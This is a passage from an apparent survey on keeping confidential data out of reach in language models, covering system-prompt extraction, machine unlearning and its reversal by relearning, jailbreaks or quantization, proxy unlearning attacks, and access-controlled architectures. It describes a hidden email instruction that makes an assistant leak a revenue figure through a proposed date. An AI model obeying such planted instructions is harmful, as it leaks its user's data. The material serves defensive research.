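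AdvGuard needs no access to the prompt, the responses or the model, and it adds about 33 milliseconds per question. Its false alarm rate of up to 3.4% may be a bigger problem. If an assistant receives 10,000 legitimate questions a day, AdvGuard could wrongly flag around 340 of them. Its analysis of linked questions starts only when a group has 30 questions, whereas most of NEVAN's captures took one message. AdvGuard would have to stop those with its check on single questions. Nayan and colleagues tested it only in English, but more than half of NEVAN's captures involved another language.

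Most of the models in these defence tests were small. Yang and colleagues' main comparison used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the models Nayan and colleagues used included GPT-2. Yang and colleagues also found that AREA worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters. But none of these studies measured how much protection an output check adds to a model like GPT-6 Astra, which already resists the usual attacks.

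### Whether to treat a system prompt as a secret

OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It says that training a model not to reveal its prompt may work but isn't guaranteed to, and prefers an independent check on the output. If a leaked prompt exposes a password or lets someone get around a limit, OWASP argues, the real problem is that the developer put the password there or relied on the model to enforce the limit. Even if the prompt never leaks, a user can work out many of its rules by watching how the application behaves.

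OWASP's 2026 list broadens the entry and renames it "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new entry covers any context that users are not meant to see but an attacker can read back. SecureFlag, a security training company, lists retrieved documents and tool descriptions among the examples. The entry therefore still covers a policy document after it is moved from the system prompt to a retrieval store.

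An operator could object, with some merit, that this advice was written for weaker models. None of the newest general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on NEVAN's list of 363 revealed the code, and about 2,700 conversations with the most resistant models yielded almost nothing. However, Gemini Nano Banana 2.1, which Google released after the researchers had finalized that list, did reveal the code. A merely curious employee would probably not get a well-protected prompt out of Claude Opus 5.5, and an attacker would need more skill or persistence than a year or two ago.

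The reply still isn't good enough for an access key. One successful attempt exposes the key, and the tests can't rule out a success rate of several percent per conversation. The protection also depends on which model the application uses, so an operator who switches to a cheaper one may lose it without noticing. Keeping the key in software that the model can't read takes very little effort and works with any model.

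The reply is stronger for a policy document that the assistant needs in order to answer questions. Its owner can't keep it out of the context, so a model that resists extraction provides useful protection. But it makes more sense to rely on that resistance to stop a user from copying the whole document than to stop someone who should not see any of it. Access checks before retrieval should block that person.

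## Experiments on removing information from weights and from context

An access check can stop a new person from reading the policy document, but it can't remove the document from a model that has already learned it. To revoke access to the document, its owner has to change that model's weights or delete the text from every system that could place it in a context. In experiments on weights, the usual methods have mostly hidden information rather than removing it, and a little further training brings it back. Deleting text from the context takes effect at the next call, but copies may survive elsewhere.

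### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means producing the same distribution of models as retraining without the data. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. If A is the training procedure, D the whole dataset and F the part to forget, an unlearning procedure U is exact when

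U(A(D), F) ~ A(D without F)

where ~ means that both sides produce each possible model with the same probability.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, call it the gold standard but consider its cost prohibitive for modern language models. That is true for a developer who trained on much of the web, but much less so for a company that fine-tuned an existing model on a few thousand internal files. If the company kept the earlier model, it can repeat the fine-tuning without the pay policy, probably in hours or days. Some designs go further and train sensitive data into detachable modules.

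Exact unlearning removes the influence of a document but may not remove the facts in it. If three emails in the training data quote a pay policy's rule on overseas bonuses, a model retrained without the policy can still learn the rule from the emails. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, therefore distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning a whole concept or behaviour. An owner who wants a model not to know the rule has to find every document that states it or use a method that targets the topic.

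Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as it would after retraining. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs the ordinary training rule backwards, so each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on text that the model should still handle well.

### How RMU scrambles a topic

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. RMU works on a model's hidden states instead of its output. One version of the paper calls the method CUT.

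1. The developer collects text on the unwanted topic and ordinary text that the model should still handle.
2. The software chooses a layer and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout.
3. It feeds the model a passage on the topic and measures how far each hidden state h(t) is from c·u, a point at a fixed distance along that direction.
4. It feeds the model an ordinary passage and measures how far each hidden state has moved from h₀(t), its value in the original model.
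5. It changes the weights slightly to reduce the total error below, and repeats the process with new passages.

total error = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² on the topic + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on ordinary text

The number α sets how strongly the method protects everything else, and Ataee and Triantafillou used 1,200. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU disturbs only a few consecutive layers, which limits the computation. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless state for any question about the topic, and can't work out an answer from it.

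The WMDP benchmark tests for this with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, RMU cut accuracy from 69.8% to 32.9% on the biology questions and from 44.2% to 25.9% on the security questions. Accuracy on general subjects fell only from 65.7% to 64.7%, but accuracy on a small set of ordinary biology questions, which are closer to the removed topic, fell from 77.5% to 60.0%. If a company used RMU to remove its pay policy from an assistant, the assistant might similarly get worse at other questions about employment.

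A model can score this low and still contain the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports cutting accuracy on the security questions from 43.1% to 26.5% without changing the weights. Extra software redirected the hidden states as the model ran, so anyone who ran the same weights without that software would have the original model. Li, Pan and colleagues had better evidence than a low score, because neither adversarial prompts nor linear probes (simple classifiers that predict answers from the hidden states) recovered the knowledge from their model. But researchers later used handwritten jailbreaks to recover knowledge from RMU models.

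### Testing whether knowledge is removed or hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard for unlearning. If unlearning has removed a model's knowledge of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the resulting weights should not depend on which year was correct. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, is zero, so even an ideal attacker who has the weights can only guess.

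Nobody can calculate how much information unlearning leaves in a large model's weights, so researchers estimated it with a relearning attack, which is brief further training to see whether supposedly removed information comes back. They collected facts that reveal little or nothing about one another, such as the years of 20th-century events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains that retraining should make the model try to answer, but can't supply the missing answers if the facts are independent.

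Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers. This covers only runs that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 25%, retraining restored much of the model's knowledge of the dates.

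The 88% recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives a recovery of about 81% of the knowledge.

The results differed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove that information. RMU again left most of it recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Those two methods may have removed nearly all of it. If the original model scored 90%, a 35% recovery rate would mean a score of 31.5%, about the same as the 31.2% that a model with no knowledge of the birth years reached after retraining.

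This result is encouraging for a company that fine-tuned a model on its pay policy, but it comes from one dataset. Tang and Khanna tested a model unlearned with SimNPO, another common method, and found that 32 steps of further training closed more than half of the gap between it and the fine-tuned model from before unlearning. Whether fine-tuned information can be removed seems to depend heavily on the method.

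Passing the test doesn't prove that the information was removed either. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact in a different place, so that retraining on some facts would not expose the others. They tried to create such a model by training one to suppress some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35% after unlearning and quickly returned to 83% after retraining, so the test still detected the suppressed information. They also say that the test can't easily be used for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest.

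### Newer tests and their traps

In 2026 Ataee and Triantafillou compared 12 unlearning methods. Their framework, TRIAGE, measures how an unlearning method changes the sensitivity of the model's weights to different kinds of text. They also ran a relearning attack on Llama 3.1 8B, training for five passes over 50 documents on the forgotten topics. Averaged over biology and security, the model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy, and the one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30.

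RMU's biology score rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, within half a point of where it had started, and the security score also returned almost exactly to its original level. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the model after unlearning. The 50 documents might have taught the model the answers again, and Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning add a lot of new information to the model. But the rise in the biology score corresponds to about 465 more correct answers out of 1,273, which is a lot to learn from 50 documents.

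Multiple-choice scores may still overstate how much an attacker can recover. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an online research report, reports that only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. A model that picks the right pay band from a list may therefore be unable to write out the policy.

A model can also regain little accuracy during relearning because unlearning damaged it broadly or removed almost nothing. In the TRIAGE experiments, the model unlearned with gradient ascent regained no accuracy because the method had reduced its score on general subjects from 65.7% to 26.8%, close to guessing. Three other methods had removed almost nothing, so the models had little to regain. With the settings that Ataee and Triantafillou used, RMU did not lower the biology score of the larger Qwen3 32B, which was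 81.5% before unlearning and 83.0% after. To judge a method, an owner therefore needs the model's scores on the removed material after unlearning and after relearning, and its score on other subjects.

### Why hidden knowledge comes back

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a supposedly forgotten answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability. After unlearning, the neurons that raise the probability kept most of their influence, which they should have lost if the knowledge had been erased. Other neurons had come to lower the probability instead. Further training can disrupt these suppressing neurons, allowing the model to give the answer again.

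Researchers retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 3B on a tenth of the forgotten facts about celebrities. Accuracy on the remaining facts rose from zero to 52.6% for the unlearning method RMU, compared with 14.8% for a new method that penalizes the growth of suppressing influences. Training on 1,000 harmless instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts also brought accuracy back to 14.3% for RMU and 33.3% for gradient difference. A company could therefore undo part of the removal by accident when it next fine-tunes the model.

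In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues offered a more mathematical explanation of why relearning attacks can undo unlearning. They used principal component analysis to separate the variation in a model's internal states into a few dominant components, which account for most of it, and many minor ones. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor components.

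Under a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses along component k after T steps is approximately

1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. Suppose that c × σₖ² is 1 for a dominant component. Five steps reverse 99.3% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, five steps reverse only 4.9%, and reaching 99.3% takes 500 steps. Minor components resist because their variance is small, so each step of retraining has little effect on them.

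By this formula, an attacker with a hundred times the budget would still succeed. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the attacker's training signals along minor components tend to cancel out, so more steps may not be enough. Their argument also relies on simplifying assumptions.

### What the best methods withstand

Xiao and colleagues used this analysis to build Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which leaves out the dominant components when calculating weight changes. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original directions, and CIR filters the dominant components out of each weight change. The table shows accuracy on biology questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 64.0% on these questions and 65.1% on general subjects.

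| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General subjects after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The full combination left accuracy close to guessing after the attack, with almost no loss elsewhere. Accuracy was also low on questions about security (25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after relearning) and the years of events (25.9% and 30.9%). These results are much better than those of the methods Deeb and Roger tested in 2024. However, CIR seems to account for most of the improvement, since adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered the biology score after relearning by only about one point.

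The best current methods can therefore withstand a relearning attack of limited size on separate facts, at least in models with around 8 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* explains why rounding can undo unlearning. Many methods change the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other abilities. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.318, rounding to the nearest tenth removes the change, because both values become 0.3.

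*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reproduced, on another model and dataset, the finding that compressing a model can restore unlearned information. It warns that a developer could test the full-precision model, find nothing wrong, and then distribute a smaller version that has recovered the information. A company should therefore test the exact version it will run. It also has to keep the removed text out of later contexts, because a model can use unlearned information again if the context supplies it.

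### When removal damages something else

Removal requests can also harm knowledge that nobody asked to remove. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy attack, in which an attacker asks a provider to forget certain people, brands or other entities to damage what the model knows about a different target. The attacker does not need to name the target and does not extract any information.

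The attack works because a model may represent unrelated entities with overlapping patterns of hidden states. The attacker searches for removable entities whose patterns closely match the target's and submits an ordinary request to remove them. When the provider changes the weights to remove those entities, it also changes the target's representation. The provider then checks only the entities in the request and reports success.

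On a correctness scale from 0 to 1, these requests lowered the average score for the targets by 0.331, compared with 0.052 for random requests containing the same number of entities. The chosen requests lowered the score for unrelated entities by 0.082. The researchers did not match the two sets of requests on how thoroughly the model forgot the entities in them, so the comparison is imperfect. The attack also worked, though usually less strongly, when the attacker could inspect only another model from the same family.

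The same damage could happen without an attacker. A company that removes former employees' records from a model might unknowingly make it worse at explaining the pay policy. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the proposed repair also brought back some of the unwanted knowledge. It raised the targets' score from 0.498 to 0.800, close to the original 0.842, but the score for the entities that the provider was supposed to remove also rose, from 0.377 to 0.590.

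### What deleting context does

Deleting information from the context can meet the definition of exact unlearning without any special method. A policy document placed in the context never changes the weights, so a call without it produces the same distribution of responses as if the model had never received it, and a relearning attack on the weights has no trace of it to recover.

This is true only if the context contains nothing derived from the document. If an answer quoted the overseas bonus rule this morning, that answer can still be in the conversation's context this afternoon, after the operator has deleted the document from the retrieval store. A memory or summary that the application made from the document can also remain.

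Other copies don't reach the model but may reach people.

- The operator's application and the model's provider may both log prompts and responses. Providers' terms commonly allow them to keep such records for a fixed period, often around 30 days, to investigate abuse, and for longer if the law requires it. Some business customers can negotiate for no retention.
- A cache can hold enough to rebuild the prompt, as the attacks on stored internal states showed. Providers usually discard such caches after minutes or hours, but a customer can rarely confirm that.
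- Tool calls copy information into other systems. If an assistant puts a salary in a web search or an email, that figure is now in the search company's logs or the recipient's inbox, and the operator's deletion doesn't reach it.
- People who read an answer may remember it, save it or forward it.

A shared cache can also leak information about prompts without anyone breaking into the server. When a request begins with text that the provider has already processed, the response may start sooner. If customers share the cache, one can submit a guess at another's prompt and time the response. Like membership inference, this only confirms a guess, so it threatens a secret with few possible values, such as a pay band, more than a whole document. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents this.

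Information in a model's context can also end up in its weights if the conversation is used as training data, as consumer chats may be. Deleting the chat afterwards does not change a model that has already trained on it. The secret's owner then has the same problem removing it as someone who put it in the weights deliberately.

### Taking back the policy document

Suppose the company withdraws its pay policy and wants every assistant to lose access to it. The table compares the work involved. The time for approximate unlearning comes from Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments on three high-end chips, and the other times are rough estimates.

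| Where the policy is and how the owner removes it | What must change | How long it takes | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a large model's original training data; full retraining | All the weights, and every copy of the old model | Weeks or months | Training records, and a search for other documents that state the same rules |
| In a fine-tuning set; return to the earlier model and repeat the fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model and every copy | Hours or days | The same records and search |
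| In either; approximate unlearning | The weights and every copy | 10–15 minutes, plus hours or days of testing | Relearning attacks, jailbreaks and tests of the compressed version, none of which can prove removal |
| In a retrieval store or system prompt; deletion | The document, its passages and vectors, then chats, memories, logs and caches | Minutes for new calls, perhaps weeks for retained copies | A search of each store, and the provider's word for what the owner can't inspect |

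Approximate unlearning is the fastest way to change the weights but the hardest to verify. Verification is particularly difficult for a single policy document because Deeb and Roger's test requires many independent facts. With two test sets of 157 questions, their margin of error was at most 5.5 percentage points. If the policy contained 50 separate rules and the company retrained on 40 of them, testing on the remaining 10 would give a margin of about 31 points. The rules are also likely to be related. A model that relearns the pay for grades 4 and 6 can make a good guess at grade 5, so a correct answer would not show that the old knowledge had survived.

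Checking the retrieval store is much simpler. The operator can search the database for the document's identifier and for sentences from its text, then confirm in the retrieval log that new questions no longer fetch passages from the document. Asking the assistant about the policy is a worse test, because the assistant might answer from an old conversation or from its weights, or fail to find a passage that is still in the store.

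Neither kind of removal affects copies the owner doesn't control. If the company has released a model trained on the policy, outsiders can keep using the old weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstructed deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning, so releasing an unlearned version may even help outsiders recover the policy. Someone who saved the policy from a chatbot's answer can keep it after the operator deletes everything.

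The owner of an access key can avoid most of this work by cancelling the key and issuing a new one. The company can also replace its pay policy, but it can't change what it paid people last year.

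## System designs that keep confidential data separable from shared weights

Unlearning methods try to remove information after training has spread it through a model's weights. Some researchers instead plan for removal before training, by limiting which weights a document can change or who may use a model trained on it. The operator can then withhold the information by switching off a module or refusing a user access. The protection depends on whether software outside the model enforces the limit, whether the limit still works against someone who has copied the weights, and how many groups with different permissions the design can serve.

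### Checking everyone who will read the answer

Bhatt and colleagues argue that checking the asker's permissions is not enough when other people will see the answer. In their main example, the email described earlier, Bob suggests a meeting and hides instructions for Alice's assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose the day of the month that matches that number. The assistant finds a revenue of $7 million in her mailbox and suggests 7 May.

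Alice is allowed to read the revenue figure, so a check on her permissions would pass, and a filter on the output would find only a date. Bhatt and colleagues say the attack would also get past CaMeL, a defence that fixes the assistant's sequence of steps before it reads untrusted text. They describe the attack step by step but report no success rates for it or for their example of a fine-tuned model that reveals pay policies, so the paper doesn't show how often these leaks happen.

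They propose extending their permission rule for training to retrieval and to everyone in the exchange. The software determines which documents are permitted before it searches. If Alice may read files A, B and C, and Bob may read B, C and D, Alice's assistant can use only B and C when it drafts a reply to Bob. The revenue figure never reaches the model, so the hidden instruction can't make the model disclose it. If a reply needs a file that Bob may not read, the assistant must get Alice's explicit consent, or leave the file out if it sends emails without her review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* recommends the same check for assistants that several people share.

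The rule makes an assistant less useful when the people in a conversation have different access rights. Adding one outside contractor could rule out nearly every internal document. The assistant would also have to switch to a public model, because no model fine-tuned on internal files would qualify. And the software has to identify everyone who will read the answer. In the earlier example, the bank manager wanted insights to send to his son, so the software would have to count the son as a participant even though only the manager was in the conversation.

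### Grouping employees by what they may read

Under the rule, almost nobody would be allowed to use a model fine-tuned on all of a company's files. A separate model for every employee would be far too expensive. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look for blocks of people and documents in which every person may read every document. Graph theorists call such a block a biclique.

If an administrator names the group, the software simply selects every document that all its members may read. Otherwise it looks for the block with the largest number of people multiplied by documents. Finding the very largest is computationally hard in general, so the software uses a shortcut:

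1. It takes each distinct access list in the company's file system.
2. It finds all the documents that everyone on that list may read.
3. It adds anyone else who may read all those documents.
4. It discards blocks with too few people or documents and keeps the one with the largest product.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who may all read 200 general documents. Its 40 engineers may also read 900 technical documents, and its 10 human resources staff may also read 300 personnel documents. The candidate block for all employees scores 100 × 200 = 20,000, the one for engineers scores 40 × 1,100 = 44,000, and the one for human resources scores 10 × 500 = 5,000. The software therefore trains a model for the engineers, whose block has the highest score. The pay policy is a personnel document, so it is left out of the training data. To train a model on it, the administrator would have to name human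 resources as the group.

Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning. The method's main strength is that its guarantee holds however much the model memorizes, because every permitted user could already open the documents. However, the access lists must be correct. Bhatt and colleagues leave mistaken and changing permissions to future work, and Microsoft's *FineACL* project is studying extraction from models trained under badly administered lists. Changing permissions could also be expensive. If the firm restricts one technical document to five engineers, it must either retrain the model or withdraw it from the other 35.

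### Combining two models to suppress what only one has seen

Training each group's model on fewer documents also lowers quality. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) tested this with a 117-million-parameter model. They treated recipes for each of ten kinds of dish as a separate access level, and did the same with reviews of each of 50 films. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On recipes the user was entitled to see, a single model trained on everything scored 15.6, while separate models for each level averaged 27.9.

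They designed DOMBA to recover most of that loss. It randomly assigns each access level to one of two halves and trains a submodel on each half. For each level, it then fine-tunes the submodel that lacked that level's documents, so that both have been trained on them. When someone with that access writes a prompt, DOMBA runs both submodels and combines their probabilities for the next word in a way that favours the lower one. A word to which only one submodel gives a high probability, perhaps because of a restricted document, is then less likely to appear.

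To combine them, DOMBA divides each probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities from the same submodel. For each word it keeps the smaller of the two results, and it rescales these so that they add up to 1. Here is the calculation for a sentence about which office a company will close, if there are only two possible words and only submodel 1 trained on the board's files:

| | "northern" | "southern" |
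|---|---|---|
| Submodel 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Submodel 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Submodel 1, divided by √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Submodel 2, divided by √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 | 0.14 | 7.00 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Rescaled | 30% | 70% |

A plain average would have given "northern" 46%. DOMBA lowers this only modestly, to 30%, because there are just two words and submodel 1 also gives the other one a low probability. If submodel 2 gave each word 50%, DOMBA would do slightly worse than averaging, giving "northern" 75% instead of 70%.

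The method works better when there are more words to choose from. Suppose there are ten. Submodel 1 gives "northern" a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, while submodel 2 gives every word 10%. DOMBA then gives "northern" 15%, compared with 50.5% for a plain average. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Segal and colleagues prove that, when the two submodels roughly agree on most of these, no token can become much more prominent than it was in the submodel that favoured it less.

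DOMBA scored 16.9 on authorised recipes, close to the unrestricted model's 15.6. The first test for leaks used a phrase of seven random words, planted 30 times in each access level's training data. In the film experiment, about one in 270 million phrases of that length was more likely than the planted one under the unrestricted model, compared with about one in five under DOMBA. A second attack tried to distinguish real cast members' names from decoys. DOMBA reduced the attack's score from 0.83 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, so some information still leaked.

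A company may find it harder to meet DOMBA's main assumption, that the two halves of the data share no secrets. If the personnel files are in one half and the finance files in the other, and both state a director's salary, both submodels may learn it, and the minimum would then not hide it. The company has to put departments that share secrets in the same half, but if shared secrets link all the departments, directly or indirectly, no such split exists. Each response also requires running two models.

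### Expert modules that an owner can withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets several organisations contribute to one model without pooling their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. All the organisations start from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. Each trains one new expert and that expert's router entry on its own data, keeps the public weights frozen, and shares only what it has trained.

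The operator can leave out any expert when the model runs. Because no other expert trained on the omitted expert's private data, this comes close to exact unlearning without retraining. An optional step might leave a faint trace of that data, since it adjusts the whole router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones.

With a public expert and seven others, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, while the public model alone averaged 42.4. Removing the news expert lowered scores for writing news and had little effect elsewhere. In a smaller comparison with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A conventional model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with about twice as much. Keeping the data apart therefore seems to lower scores by a few points when computation is not the limit.

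An expert can leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents, sampled ten continuations of each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematical data, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert included, and 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on those documents. They chose this dataset because its expert was trained on the data three times, which makes extraction easier. Ten samples per document is few, however, and Hayes and colleagues extracted much more with repeated sampling. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

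The router may also reveal information about private documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that each owner's router entry starts as the average of vectors computed from that owner's private documents, and proposes mixing in vectors from public text. The average of millions of documents probably reveals little beyond their subject. If there were only a few, it would reveal much more about each, although FlexOlmo adjusts the entry during training before the owner shares it.

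### Confining a topic to chosen weights

FlexOlmo trains each expert in a separate run. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, confines a topic to part of a model during a single run. In its simplest form, it adds one factor to the ordinary training rule, so that each weight w becomes

w − η · m · ∂(−log p)/∂w

where m is 1 if the current text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Text on the chosen topic can then change only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

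Cloud and colleagues tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to a reserved part of the model. Deleting that part initially hurt performance on general text as much as on virology text. They repaired the model with a little ordinary training, then retrained it on two virology examples. After that, its error was 0.182 above the starting level on virology text and 0.032 above it on general text. The larger increase on virology text is evidence that the method separated virology from general knowledge, but not that it removed virology completely.

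Related material also tended to collect in the reserved part of the model, even when it was unlabeled. Routing only the word "California" associated words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" with the same part. This effect, called absorption, could help a company that labels its pay policy but misses some of the emails that quote it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish confined to reserved weights. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

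They then confined knowledge of biology to reserved weights in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which took 5–6% more computation. After they deleted those weights, a relearning attack needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore normal performance. It needed the same amount for a model that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects, but only 13 million tokens for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

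Absorption may be less reliable for exact strings. The method in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which isolates repeated passages in removable neurons, worked less well when copies of the same passage had inconsistent labels. An access key pasted into a dozen configuration files could easily end up with inconsistent labels.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each topic to every layer, and the operator can switch each on or off. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM performed about as well as five separate models trained on different selections of the data, and took a fifth of the compute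 to train.

Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a text equally well. With half the training data unlabelled, a GRAM model scored 0.60 on topics whose modules were off, while a model trained after the labelled text was filtered out scored 0.85. General skill with language helps a model predict any text, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the knowledge remained. In a 26-million-parameter model, GRAM handled 20 topics, but the score on everything else was about 0.88, so the separation wasted roughly 12% of the training.

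All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer questions. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training as an assistant would blur the separation. Their relearning attack used only about half a million tokens per topic, and they expect a larger attack to recover more.

A developer may not need to train from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts in existing mixture-of-experts models. In one Qwen3.5 model, removing those experts cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 80.8% to 32.4%, and on general subjects from 80.1% to 77.2%. A low score alone does not prove that the knowledge is gone, as the unlearning experiments showed.

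### Unlocking knowledge for verified users

Someone still has to decide which users can have a module switched on. For modules that hold dangerous knowledge, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes basing that decision on verified identity. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and anyone can claim in a prompt to be a researcher. An attacker can also split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless.

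Under the proposal, a provider would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require a different check for each. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, some laboratory protocols require an identity check, and the most sensitive details require a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse restricted answers unless the user had passed the required check.

The system also has to recognise when an answer belongs to a restricted category. A classifier that reads the output could do this today, but it may be less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit that gap. Wybitul also suggests storing each category in an expert module and having outside software check the user's authorisation whenever the module activates. An attacker who kept the module inactive would lose access to the knowledge stored there. Wybitul did not test this idea, and it would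 fail if the same material were also stored in other weights. Checking the user first and loading only the permitted modules, as GRAM allows, looks safer.

Wybitul acknowledges several weak points. The system would link people's real names to sensitive questions, researchers in some countries could not get the required certificates, and some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that each have ordinary uses. Classifier errors would also inconvenience legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but it could affect most of a microbiologist's queries. Verification doesn't stop an approved user from passing on the answers, or a thief from using that person's account.

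### Enforcement, copies and the number of groups

| Design | What enforces the limit | What a copy of the weights exposes | How many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-participant check before retrieval | Ordinary software | None of the retrieved documents | As many as the file system can distinguish |
| A fine-tuned model for each group | Ordinary software, which controls who may use the model | Whatever the model learned from that group's documents | One model per group |
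| DOMBA | Software that selects and combines the submodels | Both submodels, which the thief can run separately | 50 access levels tested |
| FlexOlmo | Software that leaves out experts | Data behind every expert in the copy | 7 removable experts, so 128 combinations |
| GRAM | Software that switches modules off | Topics of every module in the copy | 20 topics tested, in a very small model |
| Identity-gated knowledge | An outside identity check, plus a classifier or the model's own routing | Everything, unless the provider removed the restricted modules | Any number of users, but probably few categories |

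Access control is weaker when a trained component enforces it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each access tier. Each request carries a token derived from the organisation's key, and a small trained router uses the token to choose an adapter. The router can choose the wrong one. Looking up the user's tier in a database and loading the matching adapter would avoid that risk.

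None of the designs protects a secret from someone who copies weights trained on it. With FlexOlmo and GRAM, the developer can reduce this risk by removing the relevant part before distributing the model, because the remaining weights were trained to contain little or none of the restricted information. DOMBA doesn't allow this, because each submodel contains restricted information from half the company.

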